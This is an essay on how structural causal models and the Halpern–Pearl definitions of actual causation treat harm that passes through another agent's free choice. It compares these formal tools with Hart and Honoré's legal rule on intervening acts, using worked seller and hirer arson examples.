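# How structural causal models treat harm that passes through another person's free choice

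## The problem and the tools: causal models and the legal rule on free intervening acts

In law, an intervening act is something a second person does between a defendant's conduct and a harm, without which the harm would not have happened. Courts must decide whether the defendant still caused the harm. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it and starts a fire. Many lawyers say that Anne caused the fire if Bob was careless and had not noticed the petrol, but that she did not if he acted out of malice. Yet in both cases Anne did the same thing, and there would have been no fire without the spill.

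Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use this pair of cases and remark that the lawyers' reasoning often seems strange to philosophers. They took the pair from a real lawsuit, *Watson v Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad* (1910). According to Open Casebook's *Watson v. Ky. & Ind. Bridge & Ry Co*, a railway tank car derailed, gasoline filled the gutters and stood in pools, and Charles Duerr threw a match into one of them. Duerr said he had lit a cigar and tossed the match away, unaware of the gasoline, but other evidence suggested that he had meant to set it alight. John Watson, who was hurt in the explosion, sued several companies but not Duerr. According to the opinion on vLex, the explosion happened on the night of 14 June 1907 and Watson claimed $20,000. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, reports the court's holding that if Duerr started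 the fire deliberately, his act would relieve the party that spilled the gasoline of liability for the fire.

### Hart and Honoré's rule

The best-known statement of the principle behind such rulings is in *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that judges who settle causal questions by "common sense" may be relying on principles that ordinary people also use, and that these principles can be written down. One is that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes, so they say that a short circuit caused a fire, not the oxygen. The other is that a "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" that exploits the situation an earlier event created "negatives causal connection" (quoted in Summers 2018, *Commonsense Causation in the Law*). The later act counts as the cause even if it was natural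 and probable and anyone could have foreseen it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law* breaks the view into steps. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of its effect. Among necessary conditions, only free, informed human acts and freak combinations of natural events qualify as causes, and the rest are background. An event of either kind causes a harm only if no other such event comes between them. When Bob acts maliciously, his act is therefore the cause of the fire, and Anne's spill is background, like the oxygen. We call that verdict on Anne chain-breaking and call Bob the intervening agent.

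An act is not free, for this purpose, if the agent does it under threat, from natural necessity or under a legal duty, or if the agent is very young, insane or very drunk. Negligence is not enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list, the intervening agent must usually intend the harm, or sometimes be reckless about it. Someone acting on a mistake or a deception is not informed. Careless Bob, for example, is not informed because he does not know that the petrol is there. The intervening agent must also, on the same list, act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied, which matters a great deal for hired wrongdoers.

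English criminal courts apply the rule strictly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who then injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because the man had made a voluntary and informed decision. Simester reports that the judges allowed exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception or mistake.

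Foreseeability tests work quite differently. Here a court wants to know whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm or, in some jurisdictions, whether the defendant could have foreseen the act that intervened. The intervening agent's freedom is beside the point. One of Simester's examples shows how far apart the two approaches can come. A man beats his victim after an argument and leaves him unconscious in a dangerous part of the city, foreseeing that a rival gang may find him. A member of the gang does find him, and deliberately shoots him dead. In criminal law the first attacker has not killed anyone, although he saw the killing coming. In tort, the law of civil compensation, a court would typically hold him liable for the death. (*Watson* was a tort case, and an unusual one for that reason.)

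This split between crime and tort is a reason to doubt that the rule describes a plain fact about causes. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law and a leading critic of the rule, argues that choices have causes like any other event, since people choose for reasons and another person's conduct can supply those reasons. Simester grants this but defends the rule on the ground that nobody should have the power, through their own deliberate choice, to make another person guilty of a crime. His argument is about fairness and the rule of law, and it has more force when the outcome is a criminal conviction than when it is liability for damages. Critics also complained that Hart and Honoré had relied only on their own sense of English usage. Summers concedes this point about method but thinks that later experiments in psychology support the two principles.

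### Giving a reason and giving an opportunity

Hart and Honoré recognised two other ways an earlier agent can be connected to the harm when their act is not a cause in this central sense. The agent may get another person to do something, which Hart and Honoré called an interpersonal transaction, or may leave that person an opportunity to do it.

Two cases show how these relations differ. In the seller case, a shop lawfully sells petrol to a customer, who burns down a building with it. In the hirer case, a person pays someone to burn the building down. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in an essay also called *Causation in the Law*, gives close parallels to both, in which A pays B to kill A's enemy and C sells B the gun. Criminal lawyers call B the principal and A an accomplice, even if A is the head of the gang and B an underling. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to say that C's sale was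 straightforwardly a cause of the death.

The hirer gives the arsonist a reason to set the fire, whereas the shop gives only an opportunity. Gardner suggests that this contrast explains much of how courts treat intervening acts, since people bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do. But he says it is "surely no causal distinction". Lawyers also disagree about how the hirer comes to be liable for the fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervening agent must act on a motive of their own to break the causal chain. On that view the hired arsonist does not break it, because the hirer supplied the motive, and the hirer is liable through that unbroken chain. On Simester's account the arsonist's act is free, deliberate and informed, so it does break the chain, and criminal lawyers need special rules on complicity to hold the hirer liable.

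### Structural causal models

As far as cause and effect go, a structural causal model starts by treating a human mediator as "just another potential link in the causal chain". Gardner puts the view that way in order to question it.

Such a model is a set of variables with one equation each. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates it with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation for FF is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, it is FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so setting L and MD determines FF, but starting a fire some other way does not change whether anyone dropped a match.

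*Endogenous* variables get their values from the model's equations, and *exogenous* variables get theirs from outside the model. A model consists of a list of these variables with the values each can take, and a function for each endogenous variable that gives its value from the values of all the others. Modellers normally put whatever makes the arsonist drop the match, including the arsonist's psychology, into an exogenous variable because they are not trying to explain it. A *context* is a setting of all the exogenous variables. If no variable feeds back into itself, working forward through the equations from a context gives exactly one value for each endogenous variable.

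An *intervention* forces a variable to take a particular value. Setting X to x means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. Interventions give an exact meaning to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. "If X had been x, Y would have been y" is true in a context if solving the altered equations in that same context gives Y = y.

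Suppose that X = x and Y = y in fact. Then X = x is a *but-for cause* of Y = y if an intervention setting X to some other value would change the value of Y. This formalizes the but-for test, which lawyers also call the *sine qua non* test. Courts begin a causal inquiry with this test, asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for what the defendant did.

### The seller and the hirer in equations

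For the seller case let S = 1 if the shop supplies the petrol, B = 1 if the buyer sets the fire and Y = 1 if the building burns. Two exogenous variables are enough: U = 1 if the shop is willing to sell, and D = 1 if the buyer is disposed to burn the building once he has petrol. The equations are

- S = U
- B = S × D
- Y = B

When the buyer has this disposition, D is 1 and the middle equation becomes B = S. In the actual context, U = 1 and D = 1, so the shop sells (S = 1), the buyer sets the fire (B = 1), and the building burns down (Y = 1).

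To test whether the sale was a but-for cause of the fire, we replace the equation S = U with S = 0 and hold the context fixed, including the shop's willingness and the buyer's disposition. Then B = 0 × 1 = 0 and Y = 0, so the building does not burn and the sale is a but-for cause. To test the buyer's act, we keep the original equation for S and set B to 0. S remains 1, because the buyer's act does not affect the sale, and Y is again 0, so the buyer's act is also a but-for cause. The test does not rank the two causes, and the sale counts as one even though the buyer's decision comes between it and the fire.

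The equation for B assumes that the buyer had no other source. If he kept a full can in his garage, the right equation would be B = D, and the sale would fail the but-for test. Gardner discusses the same worry about the gun seller and suggests describing the outcome more specifically, as a killing with that particular gun. Under that description, the seller did contribute.

The equation specifies only what the buyer does with petrol and what he does without it, not whether he acts freely. If someone held a knife to his throat, and D = 1 meant that he gave in, the equations would be the same. They would also be the same if he wrongly believed that the building was his own and due for demolition. For Hart and Honoré, coercion and mistake decide whether the causal chain breaks, but the three lines above represent neither.

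The hirer case has the same equations. Let S = 1 if the hirer pays, U = 1 if the hirer is willing to pay, and D = 1 if the other person is disposed to burn the building for money. B and Y mean what they meant before. Then S = U, B = S × D and Y = B, and the context is again U = 1 and D = 1, so the payment is a but-for cause of the fire by the same calculation as the sale. Any definition of causation that uses only the equations and the context must therefore give the same answer for the hirer's payment as for the shop's sale.

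Halpern and Hitchcock call the general difficulty the problem of isomorphism. In their example, a homeowner is away, the weather is hot and dry, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. The death depends on the weather and on the neighbour in the same way, yet several philosophers hold that only the weather was a cause. Anne's case is similar, because her negligence is a but-for cause of the fire whether Bob is careless or malicious, even in the six-variable model that Halpern and Hitchcock build to record Anne's and Bob's states of mind.

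A more detailed model does not help much here, even though Halpern insists that a situation need not have one right model and counts it a merit of the approach that people can argue openly about which model is better. In one case, the payment gives the arsonist a motive, which leads to the fire. In the other, the sale gives the buyer a full can of petrol, which leads to the fire. Each chain is now one link longer, and the two still have the same structure. Someone has to add the judgement that a motive matters in a way that a can of petrol does not, because the equations do not contain it.

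Whatever distinguishes the hirer from the shop must therefore come from outside the equations. It might be a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, a measure of each agent's share in the harm, a baseline for assessing harm, or a decision to count some causal routes and ignore others. The question for each addition is whether the second agent's free choice breaks the causal chain, so that the first agent's act is not a cause of the harm, whether it only reduces the first agent's share, or whether it leaves the chain intact.

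## Why definitions of actual cause pass through a decision

The but-for test counts the shop's sale as a cause of the fire. Researchers who based definitions of causation on structural equations mostly worried that this test misses causes, whereas someone who agrees with Hart and Honoré might hope for a more careful definition that leaves the sale out.

Halpern and Hitchcock give a standard example. An assassin poisons a drink and the victim dies, but a backup assassin would have poisoned the drink if the first had not. The first assassin's act plainly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died without it. One way to explain this is that the death depends on the act under a certain contingency, namely that the backup does nothing. It is difficult to specify which contingencies a definition may use, because a careless choice would also make the idle backup a cause.

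### The 2005 definition

The best-known answer comes from the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*. Take a model, a context, a candidate cause X = x (where X may be one variable or several) and an outcome φ, such as "the building burns". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the actual context.
- **AC2.** There is a way to divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are alternative values x′ for X and w for W, such that:
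  - (a) if X were x′ and W were w, φ would be false;
  - (b) if X were x, φ would be true, even if any selection of the variables in W took their values from w and any selection of the variables in Z took their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. AC2 is the main condition. It divides the variables into Z, which contains the process that runs from the cause to the outcome, and W, which contains the rest. Part (a) applies the but-for test after some adjustment to W. Part (b) limits these adjustments. They may reveal the effect of X, but they must not change the outcome while X keeps its actual value.

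The clause about "any selection" of W was added to handle a case in which a second agent declines to act. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. A 2001 version of the definition, which tested W only as a whole, made A's loading a cause of the death because it allowed a test in which B shoots and C does not. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains how the 2005 wording avoids this. If only C's act is changed and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so (b) fails. This result depends on B not shooting, and it is the same whether he freely chose not to or someone had tied his hands.

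### The 2015 definition

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that part (b) grew more complicated from one version to the next, and that Halpern and Pearl supported it with examples instead of an argument that it captures what it is for a cause to be sufficient. Halpern dropped part (b) in 2015. His modified definition keeps AC1 and AC3 and replaces AC2 with the single requirement that there is a set W of endogenous variables and an alternative value x′ such that φ would be false if X were x′ and every variable in W kept its actual value.

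So one may hold other variables at their actual values, but may not change them. Part (b) is then unnecessary, because if X and W all have their actual values, nothing has changed and φ is still true. The *witness* to X = x being a cause is the world in which X = x′, the variables in W keep their actual values, and φ is false.

The two definitions disagree when each of two acts is enough for the outcome. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match would burn it down. Under the 2005 definition each match is a cause, because we may suppose that the other was not dropped. The modified definition forbids that, so only the pair of matches is a cause, and each match is *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition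 is a cause under the 2005 one. The modified definition is therefore stricter, and the better one to check for a verdict that the shop is not a cause.

### Why a decision cannot break a but-for chain

In the seller case (S = U, B = S × D, Y = B), AC1 holds because the shop sold the petrol and the building burned. AC2 holds without holding any variable fixed, because the sale is a but-for cause of the fire. AC3 holds because S is a single variable. The sale is therefore an actual cause of the fire, and the witness is a world with no sale, no arson and no fire. By the same reasoning, the hirer's payment is also an actual cause.

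Holding the buyer's decision fixed to see what the sale adds does not stop the sale from counting as a cause. If we freeze B at 1 and set S to 0, Y is still 1, so the fire does not depend on the sale given the buyer's act. But the definition requires only that the fire depend on the sale under *some* set of frozen variables, called a witness. The empty set is already a witness, so it does not matter that {B} is not.

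Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under the 2001, 2005 and 2015 definitions. The proof takes W to be empty. Part (b), where it applies, is then trivially satisfied because setting X to its actual value changes nothing. Allowing other sets of variables to be held fixed can reveal more dependences, but it cannot cancel one already found. Allowing a decision to be held fixed can therefore add causes but never remove a but-for cause.

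These definitions *permit* holding variables fixed, and a definition that requires it can give a different result. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) proposes a definition that tests one route at a time, where a route is a sequence of variables each of which appears in the equation for the next. The test holds fixed any variable that lies on another route between the cause and the effect. Suppose a hirer pays two arsonists, and each starts a fire big enough to destroy the building. The payment is a but-for cause, since neither would act without it. But when we test the route through the first arsonist, we must hold the second one's act fixed, so the building burns even without the payment. The same happens when we test the route through the second arsonist, so the payment is not a cause under this definition.

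Halpern uses an example with the same structure, but no arsonists, as an objection to the proposal. Hitchcock also offers a weaker test that would count the payment as a cause. Even without that test, the verdict that the payment is not a cause doesn't support Hart and Honoré, because it doesn't depend on the arsonists' choices. Two fuses lit from one match would produce the same verdict, and a hirer who paid only one arsonist would still be a cause. A few other formal definitions also fail to count some but-for causes as causes. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) finds two such definitions among attempts to formalize the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, and treats this failure as decisive against them.

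AC1 to AC3 apply in the same way whatever a variable represents. If B meant "a relay closes" instead of "the buyer sets the fire", every step above would be the same. Only endogenous variables can be causes on Halpern and Pearl's definition, so if a modeller represents an arsonist's motives with an exogenous variable, the motives cannot be causes of the fire, although the act can.

Sometimes the result is the reverse of the legal rule. In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders a henchman to join in a murder. Both shoot at the same moment, either shot would kill, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. On the modified definition, the leader's shot is a cause, since without it neither would have fired. The henchman's shot is not a cause, because without it the leader would still have killed the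 victim, whichever other variables are held fixed at their actual values. Nor is it part of a cause, because the leader's shot satisfies the definition alone and AC3 therefore rules out the pair. The definition thus leaves out the second agent in the chain, even though he may have acted quite willingly.

Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". They add that even if the henchman obeys only with some probability, the probability that his shot is a cause remains zero. They accept the verdict for a machine, where an engineer would replace the component that drives the others. The objection is serious for the simple model, but it is less clear that it defeats the definition. The 2005 version counts the henchman's shot as a cause by supposing that the leader did not shoot. The modified version does too if one adds variables for whether one shot or both killed the victim,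 which is how Halpern treats a fire with two sources. But these repairs work by describing the shooting in more detail, and would work equally well if the henchman were a second gun wired to the leader's trigger.

### The buyer who would have gone elsewhere

The shop has a better defence if the buyer could easily have bought petrol somewhere else. Let Q = 1 if a second shop is open, and R = 1 if the buyer gets petrol there, which he does only if the first shop turns him away. The equations become

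- S = U
- R = Q × (1 − S)
- B = max(S, R) × D
- Y = B

with Q, like S, set by the context. In fact both shops are willing, so S = 1, Q = 1, R = 0, B = 1 and Y = 1.

The sale now fails the but-for test. If S is 0, R becomes 1, so the buyer sets his fire with the other shop's petrol and the building still burns. But the modified definition allows R to be held at its actual value of 0, because the buyer did not go to the second shop. With S = 0 and R = 0, he has no petrol, so B = 0 and Y = 0. The sale is therefore an actual cause under both the modified definition and the 2005 one.

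Halpern and Hitchcock handle the backup assassin this way, and Hitchcock does the same for a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot is a cause because the victim would have lived if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor still had not fired. In that case we hold the supervisor's decision fixed. In the replacement variant we hold fixed whether the buyer goes to the second shop, which is also his choice. So the shop is a cause here because we hold a free choice fixed, which is what the shop's defender wanted to do.

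The second shop is not a cause of the fire. If we close it by setting Q to 0, the building still burns with the first shop's petrol, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. The 2005 definition gives the same verdict in more steps. It lets us suppose that the first sale never happened, but part (b) then requires the fire to occur even when R is put back to 0, and it does not.

These results depend on including R in the model. With the full can in the garage and the equation B = D, S appears in no other equation and there is no variable to freeze, so the sale is not a cause under any version of the definition. If we add a variable for whether he pours petrol from the can, freezing it at its actual value of 0 makes the sale a cause again. Halpern says that under the modified definition, some variable's actual value must show how the cause operated. A prosecutor and the shop's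 lawyer could therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether the sale was a cause because they chose different variables.

### When a cause of a cause is not a cause

Another possible defense of the shop is that the sale caused the buyer's act and the act caused the fire, but the sale did not cause the fire. This requires causation to sometimes fail to be transitive. The philosopher David Lewis ruled that out by defining one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. Many others think there are clear counterexamples to transitivity.

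Hitchcock discusses two cases in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third, but the first does not seem to cause the third. In one, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and his pressing the detonator caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. In the other, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck and ducking saved him, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved his life.

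These fail for different reasons. Let D = 1 if the dog bites, and let P be 0 if the terrorist does not press the button, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. Then P = 1 + D, and the bomb explodes if P is 1 or 2. The bite affects which hand he uses, but the explosion depends on whether he presses the button. The boulder threatens the hiker but also makes him duck, and these two effects on his survival cancel out.

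Causation can be interrupted in the same way where nobody makes a decision, which suggests that the human decision in the middle of both stories is not what interrupts it. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern describes a patient who is treated by one doctor on Monday, so a second doctor does not treat him on Tuesday. Another dose on Tuesday would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused the second doctor's omission, and the omission kept the patient alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since he would have lived without it. Halpern then points out that body temperature has the same structure, though no decision is involved. Hot weather raises it, the rise sets off the body's cooling, and the cooling brings it back to normal, but the hot weather did not cause the normal temperature.

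Halpern also proves when but-for causation is safe. Suppose that X₁ is a but-for cause of X₂, and X₂ of X₃ (taking each variable at its actual value). Then X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ if

- every value of X₂ is one that some value of X₁ would produce, and
- X₂ lies on every causal path from X₁ to X₃.

The dog bite case fails the first condition, because the button gets pressed whether or not the dog bites. The two doctors case fails the second, because Monday's treatment also affects the patient directly. The original seller case satisfies both, because selling and refusing to sell produce the two values of B, and the only path from the sale to the fire goes through the buyer's act. The sale is therefore a cause of the fire, however freely the buyer acted.

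The chain fails in a case where the buyer has paraffin to hand and will use it if he cannot get petrol. Let M be 0 if he sets no fire, 1 if he uses paraffin and 2 if he uses petrol, so that M = 1 + S and the building burns if M is 1 or 2. These equations have the same form as those for the dog bite, and the sale is not a cause of the fire. But if fetching the paraffin is a separate step, it needs its own variable, and holding that variable fixed at "not fetched" makes the sale a cause again. Hitchcock's rule is that distinct events need distinct variables, while different ways for one event to happen are values of a single variable. It is sometimes hard to tell which of these applies, but the answer does not depend on whether the buyer acted freely.

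### Treating all causes alike

Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to prove a definition right. He and Pearl judge a definition by its intuitive appeal and by how well it handles examples. By that standard, the lawyers' verdict on Anne and malicious Bob looks like a counterexample, because the definition contradicts a firm intuition that many people share.

The usual answer is that the lawyers are using a narrower notion of cause. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to call only one of them the cause. Lewis was also analysing this broad notion, which includes all the causes before anyone selects among them. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, treats the presence of oxygen and dry timber as events that combine with lightning to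 produce a forest fire. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* gives an extreme example, in which the causes of sending an email include pressing the button, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion.

Nobody would mention the Big Bang if asked what caused today's snowfall. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* quotes Hall's reply to a critic who thinks this refutes an analysis that counts the Big Bang as a cause. Hall says that the critic has confused "the egalitarian sense of 'cause'" with a more restrictive one that gives great weight to salience. One could likewise reply that Anne's spill is a cause in the egalitarian sense, whatever Bob intended, and that the lawyers who deny this are using the word in a more restrictive sense.

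I find this persuasive as far as it goes.

A legislator considering licensing petrol sales needs to know that fires depend on them. A definition that excluded the sale from the causes of a fire whenever an adult made a choice afterwards would hide that dependence.

But a court that wants to know who burned the building down needs some way to select from a list of causes that includes the shop, the oxygen and the arsonist's parents. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, Hart and Honoré claimed that this selection is often a matter of fact, not legal policy, because it rests on the distinction people ordinarily draw between causes and "mere conditions". If so, the egalitarian is no longer discussing causes in the ordinary sense.

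Researchers who work on structural equations concede much of this. Hitchcock's *Three Concepts of Causation* separates causal structure, which causal models represent, from the "folk attributive" concept, which legal philosophers and social psychologists study. It suggests that the metaphysicians' concept is an untenable mixture of the two. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has chosen suitable variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations for them. They say actual causation is a more specialized notion, used to assign responsibility for an outcome after the fact, and that people asked for a cause tend to name only the best one. Halpern and Hitchcock pick the best one by comparing how normal the witnesses are. Hart and Honoré would agree that abnormality matters, but they also gave free and deliberate action a separate role, which the need to select a cause does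 not by itself justify.

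## Four ways to write a free decision into a causal model

In the seller case, the equation B = S × D means that the buyer is certain to burn the building if he has the disposition and gets the petrol. Someone who thinks that free choices break causal chains may object that this leaves no room for his freedom. In response, a modeller could give the choice a probability, treat it as an outside factor, let it override the equations, or leave its equation blank. Two of these options can remove the shop from the causes of the fire, but the modeller would have to justify either one on grounds outside the equations.

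### A choice with a probability

Suppose a customer commits arson with probability 0.3 if the shop sells him petrol and 0.01 if it does not. The equations of a structural causal model are deterministic, so chance has to enter through the exogenous variables, which here describe what sort of customer he is. In the simplest version, 10 customers in 1,000 would burn a building with or without the shop's petrol, 290 would only if they got the petrol, and 700 never would.

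In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities for cases like this, and *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) still uses the same definitions. In the notation of the seller case, they are:

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** the probability that B would have been 0 if S had been 0, given that in fact S = 1 and B = 1.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** the probability that B would have been 1 if S had been 1, given that in fact S = 0 and B = 0.

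PN is therefore the probability that the sale passes the but-for test, given that the sale and the arson both happened. If the shop serves all 1,000 customers, 300 commit arson, and 290 of those would not have done so without the petrol, so PN is 290/300, or about 0.97. If the shop refuses them all, 990 do nothing, and 290 of those would have committed arson with the petrol, so PS is 290/990, or about 0.29.

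Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general formulas. If p₁ is the rate of arson with the sale and p₀ the rate without it, PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀). These formulas assume no confounding, so that the rate among customers the shop served is the rate we would see if it served everyone, and likewise for refusals. They also assume monotonicity, which here means that nobody commits arson only because the shop turned him away.

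Monotonicity hardly matters with these figures. Since only 1% of refused customers commit arson, at most 1% can be doing it out of spite, and Tian and Pearl's bounds then put PN between 0.97 and 1 and PS between 0.29 and 0.30. Confounding matters more, because people who already plan a fire are more likely to buy petrol. If 9% of the customers the shop served would have burned something even if it had refused them, the observed rates could still be 0.3 and 0.01, but PN would fall to (0.30 − 0.09)/0.30 = 0.70.

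An unpredictable choice lowers PS but need not lower PN. If only one customer in 1,000 misuses the petrol, and none could start a fire without it, PS is 0.001 and PN is 1. PN falls when the buyer has a good substitute. If the rate of arson without the sale were 0.25 instead of 0.01, PN would be only 0.17. The shop's defence that nobody could have known what this customer would do therefore concerns sufficiency, and the fire may still have depended entirely on the sale. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility, since without confounding it makes PN greater than one half; with the original rate of 0.01, the sale multiplies the risk by 30.

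The hirer may score higher than the shop on sufficiency. If a paid arsonist sets the fire with probability 0.9, and an unpaid one with probability 0.01, PN is 0.99 and PS is 0.90. Probabilities can thus separate a typical hirer from a typical shop, which the bare equations could not do, and the same rates can be used in a measure of blame. But this separation depends on the arsonist being dependable, since a hirer who picked someone unreliable would have the same figures as the shop.

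### A choice from outside the model

Someone who believes that a free choice has no causes might replace B = S × D with B = V, where V is an exogenous variable for the buyer's will. S then has no effect on B, so the sale is not a cause of the fire under any version of Halpern and Pearl's definition.

This breaks the chain, but the model now implies that the building would have burned even if the shop had refused to sell. That is false if the buyer had no other source of petrol. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) hold in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. B = V is therefore correct only if the buyer would have burned the building without the shop's petrol.

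A person can believe that the will is uncaused without accepting that equation. They can keep B = S × D and say that D has no causes, because the buyer still needs a supply of petrol, however spontaneous his decision is.

It helps to separate the decision from the deed by letting W = 1 if the second agent decides to burn the building. If the buyer decided before he entered the shop, W is exogenous and B = S × W, so the sale is a cause of the fire but not of the decision. The hired arsonist decides because of the money, so W = S × D and B = W. Treating his decision as exogenous would omit its dependence on the payment. The two models distinguish giving someone an opportunity from giving him a reason, but both keep an unbroken causal chain from the first agent's act to the fire.

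People also routinely explain their own choices by what someone else did. Pearl (2009) points out in *Epilogue* that Adam is already an expert in causal arguments a few hours after eating the forbidden fruit. Adam says that the woman handed him the fruit and he ate it, and Eve says that the serpent deceived her. The two excuses are equally good as causal explanations, but Hart and Honoré could accept Eve's more readily than Adam's, because a deceived person's choice is not informed.

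### A choice that overrides the model

We can instead treat a free choice like an intervention. We start with the original equations, but once the buyer freely decides to burn the building, we replace B = S × D with B = 1. Setting S to 0 then makes no difference to the fire, while setting B to 0 still prevents it. The buyer is therefore a cause of the fire and the shop is not, as Hart and Honoré say.

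In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2013) writes an intervention on X as do(x). The book also distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, which observers can predict from the agent's motives and circumstances and treat as evidence about them. An action is an option seen from inside, by an agent who can't treat it as evidence in the same way because they are still deciding whether to take it.

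Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, uses a visit to the doctor to show what goes wrong if a deliberating agent ignores this. People who go to the doctor are more likely to be seriously ill, so a patient who treated the visit as evidence of illness would stay at home to lower the chance of being ill. The patient should instead ask what would follow from do(visit), which cuts the visit off from its usual causes, including the illness.

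A buyer deciding whether to start a fire should compare do(B = 1) with do(B = 0). A shopkeeper deciding whether to sell the petrol should compare do(S = 1) with do(S = 0) and leave the buyer's equation alone, because what the buyer does with the petrol is one of the consequences of selling it. If the shopkeeper replaced that equation with B = 1, refusing to sell would seem pointless. Pearl's distinction therefore lets agents cut the causes of their own decisions while they are making them. Hart and Honoré need a court to cut the causes of someone else's decision after the event, and to do so for the buyer but not for the shopkeeper.

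*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) quotes the philosopher Huw Price's view that intervention is "ineliminably perspectival". A program described in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) illustrates this view. It infers what a user is trying to do and sometimes acts on the user's behalf. In the paper's model, the user's acts follow from the user's plans, while the program's acts are interventions that do not depend on anything earlier. A model built from the user's side could instead treat the user's acts as interventions and the program's acts as the results of earlier causes.

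A court is on neither side, so it needs some other reason to treat the buyer's act as an intervention. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) asks how someone could learn which events are her own actions, and concludes that she can classify them unambiguously only if no hypothesis offers a competing explanation. In the seller case, the court has a good competing explanation, that a man disposed to arson got petrol. Perhaps the court could ignore it for a while. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) argues that we can see an action as aimed at an end only if we isolate it "momentarily" from its causes. That could help a court decide whether Bob meant to start the fire, but it gives no reason to leave out those causes when the court considers Anne.

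It is also unclear which agents should get this treatment. Careless Bob decided to throw his cigarette too. A man threatened with a knife deliberates, perhaps more than most arsonists do, and so does someone who burns a building for money. If deliberation is enough, they all break the causal chain, including the people Hart and Honoré expressly exclude. A modeller can stipulate that an act overrides its equation only if it is free, deliberate and informed, but then the model reproduces the legal rule only because someone has written the rule into it. Simester's argument about fairness might justify that stipulation, but I don't see how anything in the causal structure could.

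### A choice left open

A less drastic option is to give the choice no equation and let the agent choose a decision rule instead. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes causal games, in which some variables are decisions and others record how well each agent does. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also specifies no structural equations for decision variables. A decision rule gives the probability of each option given what the agent observes. Once every agent has a rule, the model becomes an ordinary causal model.

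Suppose the hirer pays by putting cash in a locker (S = 1) that the arsonist can open only after the building has burned. The locker has a window, so the arsonist can see whether the cash is there. Leaving chance aside, he has four possible rules: always burn, never burn, burn only if there is cash, and burn only if there is none. Since there was cash and he burned the building, his rule was either "always burn" or "burn only if there is cash". The cash is a but-for cause of the fire only if he followed the second rule.

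To choose between them we need to know how he decides. If he values the cash at 10 and the effort and risk of setting the fire at −4, and he does whatever is best for himself, he will burn the building only if he sees the cash, so the cash is a cause. If he values the effort and risk at 0, he has no reason to prefer one rule to the other, and the model doesn't determine whether the cash is a cause. Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers in such cases, one for each rational outcome of the game. We can then ask whether a claim holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of rules in which each agent responds as well as possible to the others. So a decision node doesn't break the causal chain, but we may need a description of the agent's reasons to tell what caused the harm.

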